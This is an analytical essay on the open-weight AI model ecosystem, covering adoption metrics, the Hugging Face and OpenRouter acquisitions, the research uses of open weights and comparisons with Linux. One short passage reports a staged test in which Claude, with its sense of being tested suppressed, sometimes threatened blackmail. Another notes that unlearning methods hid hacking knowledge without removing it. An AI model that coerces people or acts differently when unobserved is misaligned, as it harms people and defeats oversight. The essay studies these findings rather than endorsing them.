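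Lambert and Brand count derivatives using a Hugging Face label that names the model each one was made from. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. All Chinese models together had 70% that month, so the others, including DeepSeek and Kimi, had only about 1%. Qwen's February share may have been unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 that month, but it had been at least 40% since May 2025.

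Some of the sixfold growth may come from a change of method, because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data. They also mention over 3 billion downloads for the same models and period without reconciling this with the 2.04 billion. Lambert has a reason to stress China's lead, since he founded the ATOM Project to promote American open models and has helped build Olmo. Still, the lead is too big to depend on these details, and it also appears in usage on OpenRouter, where Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

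### Why a download is not a user

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated programs. If a software team's tests fetch a small model whenever someone changes the code, 50 changes a day produce 1,000 downloads in a month of 20 working days without anyone using the model. But Fireworks can download Kimi once and serve that copy to all of Cursor's customers.

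A model can be downloaded often without being used to build products. By 23 May 2026, one of the Pythia research models, with only 160 million weights, had 13.4 million downloads, compared with 11.7 million for Kimi K2.5. The Pythia model had been out for about three years and Kimi for four months. Still, nobody would build a coding product on a model as weak as that Pythia, and most of its downloads probably come from researchers and automated tests.

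Download counts therefore tend to overstate the use of small models and understate the use of large ones. Qwen's lead in actual use is probably smaller than its lead in downloads, at least outside China. Inside China, downloads may instead understate its lead, because the count omits ModelScope, Alibaba's own hosting site, which many people there use.

Lambert and Brand partly correct for size with a "relative adoption metric", which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

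relative adoption = *D* / *C*

Here *D* is the model's downloads a given number of days after release, and *C* is the downloads of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, had 166,000 downloads after a week, compared with about 24,000 for the tenth-placed model in its class, so it scored roughly 7. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after six months, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. American developers look much stronger on this measure than in the totals. But the measure still counts downloads, and DeepSeek's customers mostly use hosted copies.

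Token counts avoid this problem but have others. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter within about a month of its release, a rise barely visible in the download figures. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August, but the data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model made the list. Llama models were still getting millions of downloads.

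Derivative counts leave out unpublished models. Composer 2, one of the best-known derivatives of a Chinese model, is not in Moonshot's total because Cursor did not publish the weights. Qwen's 69% is a share of published derivatives, many of them by hobbyists and researchers, and may be weak evidence of what companies build.

### How decentralised is it?

Open weights in principle let thousands of firms build without permission. Huang counts more than 200,000 companies on Hugging Face, but most of them choose from a short list of models. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) calls adoption "brutally concentrated" and says only the most successful models get any. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

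The leader has changed quickly, however. Models from the French company Mistral were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, Meta's Llama for 44% in August 2024, and Qwen for 69% in February 2026. Developers starting a new project can easily pick a different base, so most new work can move to a better model within a year. Existing products change more slowly. Lambert observes that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it, which helps explain why Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026.

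Companies that depend on Qwen face a less immediate risk than companies that depend on Claude. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Qwen's users would keep the models they had but would have to look elsewhere for the next version. That could become a serious problem for a product whose rivals improve every few months.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a programme to retain staff, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December, the companies still needed regulators' approval and expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned on 1 December, but Hugging Face's chief executive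 said the deal was still going ahead.

Nvidia is paying 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, so it must want more than the revenue. One familiar motive, according to Fortune (2026), is that open models help sell Nvidia's chips. An analyst quoted by Deutscher also expects Nvidia to see which models and designs are becoming popular weeks before this is reported in the news, and to plan its chips accordingly. Its rivals AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which all invested in Hugging Face, will receive part of the purchase price but won't get access to this data.

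Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model developer, cloud and type of chip, and that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use it. He makes no promise about what Nvidia may do with the data. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia already contributes more models to the site than anyone else. It has also been in talks to buy Reflection AI, the developer of Beam, or to invest more in it.

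Nvidia has good reason to keep its word, because developers who felt pushed around could upload their models elsewhere. A more plausible danger is gradual neglect of competitors. If Hugging Face's engineers made Transformers work well on Nvidia's chips first and on AMD's a few months later, that would break none of Huang's promises but would give customers another reason to buy from Nvidia. Any one company could move to another hosting site fairly easily, but it would be much harder for everyone to move together, because so much software downloads its models from Hugging Face by default.

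### Stripe and OpenRouter

OpenRouter announced on 19 August that it was joining Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses. It gave no price and said the companies expected to complete the deal "in the coming weeks", subject to the usual conditions. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. OpenRouter was handling over 10 trillion tokens a day at the time of the announcement and about 36 trillion by late November.

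A router could favour the hosts that pay it best, and customers might not notice, because they see the answer but not how the host was chosen. OpenRouter promises to keep routing according to "what's best for you, the user". This is easier to believe with Stripe as the owner than it would be with Nvidia, since Stripe sells neither chips nor models. Competition should also discourage favouritism. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that routing may become a commodity, and Vercel already offers a similar service. Customers who distrust OpenRouter can switch to a competitor or buy directly from a host such as Fireworks, usually by changing a few lines of code.

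## Which research depends on open weights?

Open-weight models have a far larger share of scientific papers than of business spending, but many of the scientists who use them don't need access to the weights. A researcher who wants to switch off part of a model and see what it can no longer do needs the weights. One who studies how training shapes a model may also need the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A historian who wants ten thousand letters sorted by subject can use a closed model, because the task requires only the model's answers.

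### What access does each kind of research need?

People who study how models work often look at the activity inside them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by that number, to the model's running state. For each token, the researchers kept the most active neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They needed the weights because no API lets customers switch neurons off, but they didn't need to know what Alibaba had trained the model on.

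Research on training can require much more than open weights. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues released Pythia for research, with 16 models, 154 checkpoints of each, and the training data in the order used in training. In one experiment, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% of the data and resumed training from a late checkpoint. The resulting models scored lower on tests of gender stereotyping. Nobody outside Moonshot could do this with Kimi, because its training data is not public.

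Other questions about training can be answered with weights alone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested "unlearning", which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. They examined neuron activity in published models that had already gone through it. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which someone who saw only the models' answers could easily have missed.

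In other fields, researchers mostly use models as tools. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), a study of which models scientists use, itself used three. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 drafted a list of model names, which people then checked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled sample passages. Dunivin then fine-tuned SciBERT, a small, older model for scientific text, on those labels and ran it on millions of passages. Only the fine-tuning required access to weights. A closed model could have labelled the samples, but researchers could not be sure of repeating the work if the model's owner withdrew it.

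| Purpose | Access needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what happens inside a model | Weights | Tigges and colleagues switch off neurons |
| Find out what further training changed | Weights, ideally from before and after | Shone and Dunlap examine unlearning |
| Test the effect of particular training data | Weights, checkpoints and data | Pythia with changed pronouns |
| Sort or label material in another field | Outputs, or weights for fine-tuning | Dunivin classifies scientific papers |

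### The case against closed models in research

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are unsuitable for most research about language models. One reason is that their owners change and withdraw them, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. Another is that a product may contain more than a model, so a chatbot's skill at arithmetic may come from a hidden calculator.

Many experiments also need information that closed models don't provide. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands that someone who forgot her pillow could fill an old sweater with leaves but not with water. The model is unlikely to complete a sentence about the sweater with either word, so the researcher needs to check whether it assigns "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Some APIs report the probability of the words the model chose. GPT-3 and a rival of the same period also did so for words the researcher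 chose, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no later API that does.

Asking the model which ending makes more sense is a poor substitute, because it tests whether the model can answer questions about sentences, which favours large and heavily fine-tuned models. Asking the model to state a probability also works poorly, because a model that writes "80% likely" after a medical diagnosis may have assigned that diagnosis a quite different probability internally.

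Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some purposes. A single success is enough to show that a task is possible, and a researcher can use any model to propose a solution that someone can check. People who study how ChatGPT affects its users have to study ChatGPT. Closed models could also be suitable for measuring and comparing performance if their owners kept old versions available and let researchers run the model without the surrounding product. Outsiders cannot study a closed model's internal workings.

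Closed models may be the only ones good enough for some research. Michaelov and colleagues argue that claims of superior performance depend on the same unreliable comparisons, so reported scores alone are not a good reason to choose a closed model. This seems too strict for researchers who use models as tools, because they can test several models on their own material. Dunivin, for example, compared DeepSeek's labels with people's labels for 150 passages. If a closed model passes such a test and the open-weight ones fail, using it is reasonable, even though others may be unable to repeat the work later.

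Michaelov and colleagues respond to the complaint that open-weight models are expensive and hard to run. They point out that many hosts offer the models cheaply, and that research services in the United States and Europe let scientists examine the internal activity of popular ones for free. A researcher who suspects that a host has set a model up badly can run the same weights elsewhere.

They also concede that access to weights doesn't guarantee sound conclusions. A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions, which is hard to detect from the weights. They therefore recommend using fully open models where possible, and name Pythia, OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. But Pythia is far weaker than current frontier models, so a researcher who traces its behaviour back to its data can't assume that the same explanation holds for Claude or Kimi.

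### What scientists use

Dunivin searched 21 million full-text articles, published up to June 2026, for the names of language models. A name alone doesn't show that a paper used the model. "Solar" is a language model, but in most papers the word refers to the sun, and many papers that mention GPT-4 only describe other people's work.

To remove such cases, Dunivin used one classifier to check whether an ambiguous name referred to a model and another to check whether the paper's authors had used it. The software hid the name, so the classifiers relied on the surrounding text. A third classifier removed disclosures that authors had used a chatbot to polish their prose. The search found possible model names in about 340,000 papers, and 157,446 papers published since January 2023 remained at the end.

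The classifier that judged whether a passage described using a model agreed with DeepSeek's labels on 89% of test passages. A paper counted as using a model if even one passage was classified as positive, so a paper that mentioned Llama ten times without using it had ten chances to be counted by mistake. The figures for papers that discuss many models are therefore probably a little high.

Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models from papers that used several. Researchers who use a single family have usually chosen it as a tool, while those who use several are often comparing models, so they include open-weight ones almost by default. The table shows the share of papers in each group that used each family in the first half of 2026.

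| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

GPT's share of single-family papers was 80.9% in 2023, so the open-weight share has grown substantially in three years. But the gains have been uneven. Llama fell from 12.0% of single-family papers in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, and Mistral accounted for less than 1%. Chinese models, mostly Qwen, made up about 61% of the open-weight choices in these papers.

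Dunivin argues that this isn't a turn to open science, because a commitment to openness should also lead researchers at Chinese institutions to choose Western open-weight models more often, and it hasn't. In a statistical model that adjusted for publication date and research area, single-family papers from Chinese institutions had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no apparent link to China. For other open-weight models, the chance was 15.0% for papers from Chinese institutions and 18.5% for papers with no apparent link to China.

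This argument is weaker than it looks. Each paper in this group uses only one family, so choosing Qwen means not choosing Llama. A researcher in Shanghai who cared deeply about openness might still pick Qwen because it handles Chinese better. Llama's decline is stronger evidence, because scientists moved to other models while its weights remained as available as before. Price, quality and language probably matter more to most researchers than openness does, though Dunivin acknowledges that no one can infer motives from the data.

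Chinese institutions account for about 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023. Papers with no apparent link to China contributed 9.2 of the 23.1 percentage points of growth, so the change is not confined to China. The regional figures are less certain than the totals because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen alone.

The study counts scientists who query Qwen through an API the same as those who analyze its weights. Like download counts, it is therefore good evidence of which models scientists choose, but not of whether they need open weights.

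### Proofs that anyone can check

Closed models produced the leading mathematical results of 2026, so open models do not drive research in every field. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

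These proofs fit the exception that Michaelov and colleagues make for solutions that someone can check. A proof is correct or incorrect whatever produced it, so mathematicians can rely on the result without access to Claude. They would need the model, and a record of how Alpöge guided it, to find out how Claude reached the proof or how often it fails on similar problems.

In this case, the openness of the checking software mattered, rather than that of the model. Lean is free, and volunteers built much of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics. When a computer can verify the answers, the most capable model has a clear advantage, and its owner can keep the weights private without weakening the evidence.

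### When a laboratory studies its own model

Closed laboratories also do some of the most ambitious research on how models work, because they have their own weights. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has in mind but has not written down. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the model's running state at one layer, or stage of the calculation, affects what the model may say later. For each layer they compute

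*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer),

where *h* is the running state, a long list of numbers. *J* is a table that shows how much each number in the final state moves when a number at the chosen layer changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand texts and over later positions in each text. Applying *J* to the current state, and then the model's own step for turning a final state into words, gives a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to say.

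In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This is good evidence that Claude used the pattern to work out its answer.

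Nobody could have done this through an API, because computing *J* requires working backwards through every layer, and the replacement requires changing numbers in the middle of a calculation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) needed even more access for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, because they trained two copies of a Claude model, one to describe the model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct that activity from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it.

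Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, but they can try the methods on open-weight models. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens and helped set up a public demonstration on such models. It also invited comments from outside experts, which appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. His agreement is more convincing because he works for a competitor, but he suspected that some finer details might not carry over between models.

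Elie's *J-space, open models* soon went further, measuring how long a small change at one layer keeps affecting the model's output. In 128-token texts, the effect in the middle layers of one Qwen model was still 56% as strong after 96 tokens as after 12. In 4,096-token texts, the figure was only 26%, so the short texts had made the effect look more durable than it was. Elie, who does not claim to be an expert, says an AI agent using Anthropic's closed model Fable ran the experiments almost by itself and wrote most of the article.

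In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. They changed the averaging to reduce noise and released their code with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. A closed laboratory introduced the method, and open weights let other people test it and build on it.

Their work supports the general finding that language models represent such concepts internally, but experiments on Qwen can't confirm what Anthropic found in Claude. For example, when Anthropic suppressed the patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented suspicion of being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail in a staged scenario, which it never did otherwise. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of this result or get special access to the model, as some safety auditors do.

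### Two studies of neurons

For several years, many interpretability researchers avoided studying single neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers instead trained a second model to separate the mixture into cleaner "features", but opinion has begun to shift. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with such features, so the second model may be unnecessary.

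In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire in October, Cammarata argues that most neurons were understandable all along. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves and estimates that roughly 90% of the halves in the open-weight Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The paper reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, so outsiders can now do this kind of work on models fairly close to the frontier.

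In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better models and tools explain some of the change, but a lot depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as related, but a stricter judge might call them separate. He acknowledges that such choices affect the percentage and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

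Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, came to a similar view in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they examine what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to questions on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what they add, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. That figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%, because Shone and Dunlap counted occasions and Cammarata counted neurons.

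A study from Goodfire and a study from Anthropic both depend on open weights. Anyone with a suitable computer can download Llama and check whether neuron 2,760 in layer 28 adds "John".

People have already started to check Goodfire's work. Eighteen days after Tigges and colleagues published their figures, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported tests on 23 open models. inneratom-ai allowed prediction error to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

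The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure excluded a block of neurons that is always on. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. That share is still small, so the correction weakens Goodfire's result but doesn't overturn it. Nobody has yet tested the 90% estimate independently, but inneratom-ai plans to and doesn't need permission from Goodfire or Alibaba.

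Neither study shows whether Claude's neurons are equally easy to understand. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that laboratories keep the architectures of their closed models private, so outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques would work on them, though at least some of the techniques probably would. Anthropic could run the tests on Claude and publish the results, but other researchers could repeat them only on different models.

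## Does the history of Linux show what will happen?

The history of Linux only partly supports the view that open-weight models will overtake closed ones, though people who expect this often cite it. Ré (2023), in *AI's Linux Moment*, suggested that AI might be at the start of an age of major open models that would last and be widely used. But Linux beat paid systems on servers and not on desktops, and the process that improved it year after year works poorly for models. Android, which one company funded and steered, is a closer match for open-weight models.

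### From a hobby to the standard for servers

In August 1991 Linus Torvalds, a 21-year-old student in Helsinki, announced that he was writing a free operating system, "just a hobby, won't be big and professional". He was working on the kernel, the core program that divides a computer's processor time and memory among other programs. Unix, the system that universities and large companies used, cost too much for individuals with ordinary PCs. Other programmers were working on free alternatives, and Torvalds later said he would probably not have written Linux if one of them had been ready.

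Torvalds's first licence did not let people charge for copies. In 1992 he switched to the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the program. Anyone who passes on a modified version must give the recipients its source code under the same terms, a rule known as copyleft. Companies could therefore build businesses on Linux, but none could sell an improved version and keep its source code secret. This made it safer for competitors to work on the same code.

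Over 100 people were developing Linux by 1993. IBM, Oracle and Compaq announced their support in 1998. In December 2000, IBM said it had put about $1 billion into Linux and would invest a similar amount the next year. IBM sold servers and consulting, and a free operating system left its customers with more to spend on both. By 2015, companies were paying more than 80% of the kernel's developers.

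Red Hat earned money from Linux's free code by selling subscriptions to a tested version, with security updates and support. IBM bought Red Hat in 2019 for $34 billion. Cloud providers such as Amazon rent out computers that run Linux and pay no licence fee for the kernel. Microsoft, which once called Linux a "cancer", now rents out Linux machines and publishes its own version.

In 2012, sales of Linux servers overtook sales of all other Unix servers combined, and by 2017 all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers ran Linux. However, Windows and Apple's systems remained dominant on desktop computers. A company with 10,000 servers could avoid 10,000 licence fees and had engineers to deal with problems. A home user saved one fee, often hidden in the price of the computer, and might lose access to familiar programs such as Microsoft Office.

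### Android, the open system with an owner

Google released Android, a phone operating system built on the Linux kernel, in 2008 to protect its search business. It paid phone makers to use Android, according to Interconnects. Interconnects also quotes a 2009 memo in which the Google executive Jonathan Rosenberg praised open systems at length but made an exception for Google's search and advertising products, because he thought publishing their code would hurt users.

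*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that Android's release attracted app developers and customers without making it easier for anyone to compete with Google on the operating system. Anyone could copy the published code, but Google's app store was not part of it. Phone makers that wanted the store had to promise not to sell phones running versions of Android that Google had not approved. The European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion in 2018 over this and related practices.

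By 2013, three-quarters of new smartphones ran Android. Apple kept the iPhone's system closed and has taken most of the industry's profits for years with a much smaller share of phones. OpenRouter shows a similar split for AI in late 2026, with open-weight models handling most of the tokens and closed models receiving most of the money.

### What is free software worth?

Free software barely appears in sales figures, so Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated what it would cost to replace. In a 2024 working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation, they put the cost of rewriting all widely used open-source software once at $4.15 billion. If every firm had to rewrite the open-source software it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion.

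Wladawsky-Berger (2024), in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*, explains the method. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the lines of code in each package, estimated how many hours programmers would need to write them, and multiplied by wages. This gave a cost *c* for each package. They then estimated *n*, the number of firms that use it, from scans of companies' software and of nearly nine million websites. The two totals are

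cost of writing everything once = sum of *c*

cost if every firm writes its own = sum of *c* × *n*.

The second total is about 2,100 times the first, so the average dollar of programming serves roughly 2,100 firms. Under different assumptions, the first total ranges from $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion and the second from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues add the $8.8 trillion and conclude that, without open-source software, companies would spend about 3.5 times as much. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that few firms would write their own replacement and most would buy one from a company that had written it once. An appendix to the paper puts the figure for this case at only $177 million.

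Whitacre is right that the $8.8 trillion describes a world nobody would choose to live in. But $177 million is also hard to believe, because it is about a twenty-third of the roughly $4 billion that the same paper estimates the code would cost to write. The real cost of losing free software would probably fall between $4 billion and $8.8 trillion, depending on what the new sellers could charge. heise online's *Harvard study* reports that more than $5 trillion of the larger figure comes from packages in a single programming language, Go.

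Nagle (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. He estimates that users would lose at most $1.23 billion a year without open models, and says this echoes research showing that open-source software creates trillions in value. The two estimates are not comparable, because the first assumes that customers who lose an open model would buy a closed one, while the second assumes that they would have to write their own software. The gap between the estimates would be far smaller if both used the same assumption.

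### Zuckerberg's prediction

Mark Zuckerberg gave the best-known version of the Linux argument in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that the big computer companies had each paid to develop a closed version of Unix, and that few people imagined such advanced software could come from anywhere else. Developers first adopted Linux, he argued, because it was cheap and they could change it. In time it became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix, with more products built around it.

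Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way. Llama 2 had matched only older models, but Llama 3 was competitive with the best, so he predicted that Llama would lead the industry from 2025. Meta has since kept its strongest model closed, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, says it generally won't open its most capable models, according to Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026).

Meta's retreat doesn't refute the argument, because Moonshot and others have kept publishing strong models. A bigger weakness is that Linux copied an existing system, Unix, whose design changed slowly. Torvalds could use the manual for Sun's version to look up what each system call, or request to the kernel, should do. Open-model developers have no such manual for Claude, and they have to match a model that Anthropic replaces every few months.

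### Can outsiders improve the shared product?

A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can submit a fix of a few lines, and if the maintainers accept it, all later versions include it. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, sees this as the main thing open models lack. Users of free software share the cost of fixing and extending it, while the developer of an open model bears almost the whole cost of the model.

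Fine-tuning Kimi to correct a weakness produces a separate derivative model. Moonshot cannot paste the change into its next model, because that model will have different weights, but it could reuse the training examples if their owner published them. Jamison and Yu draw the same contrast with Linux, arguing that outsiders' work helps the developer's next model rather than the current one.

Companies also keep many of their improvements private, as Cursor did with Composer 2. A copyleft licence might not have changed this. The GNU licence applies when someone passes on a copy, and Cursor's customers use Composer 2 as a service without receiving the weights.

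Laboratories can build on one another's know-how more easily than on one another's weights. Lambert cites two studies suggesting that about 80% of the computation behind a leading model goes into research and development, and the rest into the final training run. Suppose a laboratory would spend $500 million on computing, $400 million of it on experiments. If its competitors' reports let it skip half the experiments, the bill drops to $300 million. Lambert thinks the Chinese laboratories help one another this way through very detailed technical reports, and calls this sharing the closest equivalent to open-source software that AI has. But companies often turn open tools into better private versions. In May, Lambert knew of no truly open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on models that, like Ergo, use only part of their weights for each token.

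### The price of the next version

Each new version of Linux keeps most of the old code. The kernel grew from about 10,000 lines in 1991 to more than 23 million in 2018, and thousands of people each contributed a small part. A new base model, however, usually needs another enormous training run. Developers can train an existing model further, as Cognition and Cursor did, but they depend on someone else to pay for the next base model.

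Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* predicts that the cost of a competitive model will rise from millions of dollars to billions. If so, one or two generations of a single model could cost as much as rewriting all the widely used open-source software in Hoffmann and colleagues' study.

Lambert proposes that companies split the cost of a model. If it costs $2 billion, ten members would pay $200 million each and fifty would pay $40 million each. Software companies already have such an arrangement in the Linux Foundation, which has roughly 1,500 member companies, according to the foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. Nvidia has started a coalition around its Nemotron models, but Lambert describes it as one wealthy company's attempt to start such a consortium. Nvidia might also withdraw if Nemotron competed too well with the models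 of Nvidia's biggest customers.

Lambert admits that he instinctively expects a consortium to fail, because the people who train a good model must fit chips, data and software closely together and cannot serve every member's wishes. Linux developers put most of their effort into one kernel, but open-model developers have so far preferred to train their own models, so they pay for many separate training runs. In October, Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 open-weight models from Chinese companies that were better than any Western one except the new releases from Meta and Reflection AI.

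Corporate money is no obstacle to a Linux-like outcome, since companies paid many of the people who built Linux. Linux benefited from having many companies pay for the same software. Nobel and colleagues rely on a contrast between the volunteers who built Linux and the corporations that build models, but they also point out that almost half of open-source contributors in a 2020 survey were paid by their employers for the work. The share was even higher for the Linux kernel.

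### Repairing a model, or taking it over

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the comparison with software. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that people can read an open program's source code but "can't see inside the model", so the usual benefits of people building on each other's work don't quite apply. He calls open source a "red herring" (also reported in Fortune, 2025) and says he cares only whether a competing model is better than Anthropic's.

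Amodei's first point was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Goodfire and others have since worked out what many neurons in open-weight models do. But repairing a model takes much more than understanding its neurons. A programmer can change the line that causes a fault and test the few functions that use it. Fine-tuning changes many weights, and it may damage unrelated skills or only hide the problem, as most unlearning methods seemed to do in Shone and Dunlap's tests.

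The right to fork, meaning to copy a project and continue it independently, also protects software users more than model users. When the database company Redis tightened its licence in March 2024, outside contributors had everything they needed to keep developing the last free version, which they did under the name Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and the Linux Foundation.

People who fork Llama lack what they would need to train its successor. Even people who fork a full release such as Olmo have to pay for the training. As Llama fell behind, developers mostly moved to Qwen instead of working together to continue Llama. Switching protects them well as long as someone else keeps publishing good models.

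### Running a copy

An extra copy of Linux costs almost nothing to run because it uses a small part of a computer that its owner needs anyway, but a large model takes up several expensive chips. In the same interview, Amodei says of open models, "It's not free," because someone has to run them and make them fast. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he added in August 2026 that open models only partly address the concentration of economic power, since people need computing power to train and run them.

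The cost of chips makes a Linux-like price of zero impossible, but it doesn't give closed models an advantage, because their owners have to pay it too. Openness does affect competition, contrary to Amodei's view, because rival hosts of an open-weight model can undercut one another. Lambert overstates the cost of open models when he writes that using one off the shelf will "almost always be more expensive" than a closed service. That may be true for a firm that runs its own copy for a few employees, but hosted open-weight models are usually far cheaper per token.

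### When is good enough good enough?

A company's web server has to be stable, fast and secure. Once Linux met those needs, improvements to closed Unix were worth little to most buyers. Many uses of AI are reaching the same point. For example, a firm that uses a model to sort customer emails gains nothing if the model can also prove theorems.

For AI as a whole, though, the best models keep making new kinds of work possible. Suppose the total value of work that AI can do triples every year, and open-weight models trail closed ones by six months. Open-weight models can then do the work that closed models could do six months ago, which is worth 1/√3, or about 58%, of today's total. Only closed models can do the other 42%. If growth slowed to 20% a year and the lag stayed the same, that share would fall to about 9%.

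This simple calculation ignores customers who pay for higher quality on work that both kinds of model can do. But it shows why open models' short lag hasn't hurt the closed laboratories much, since the value of a lead depends on how fast the frontier moves. Linux had the advantage of competing with a product that had nearly stopped changing in the ways that mattered to its buyers.

### Telling an open victory from a lasting split

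Competition between hosts makes it more likely that open models will win, and so do the many companies that profit when models are cheap, much as IBM profited from a free operating system. The rising cost of new versions and the lack of a common base that everyone improves make a lasting split between open and closed models more likely. The speed at which frontier models improve could favour either outcome.

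| What to watch | If open-weight models follow Linux | If the split lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developers' sales | Fall as customers leave | Keep growing |
| Large companies that publish weights | Publish their best models | Publish their second best |
| Funding for new open models | Many companies pay for a common base | Each developer pays alone, or Nvidia pays |
| A leading open developer stops | Others continue its model | Users switch to another model |
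| Gap on new, difficult tasks | Shrinks and stays small | Opens again with each closed release |

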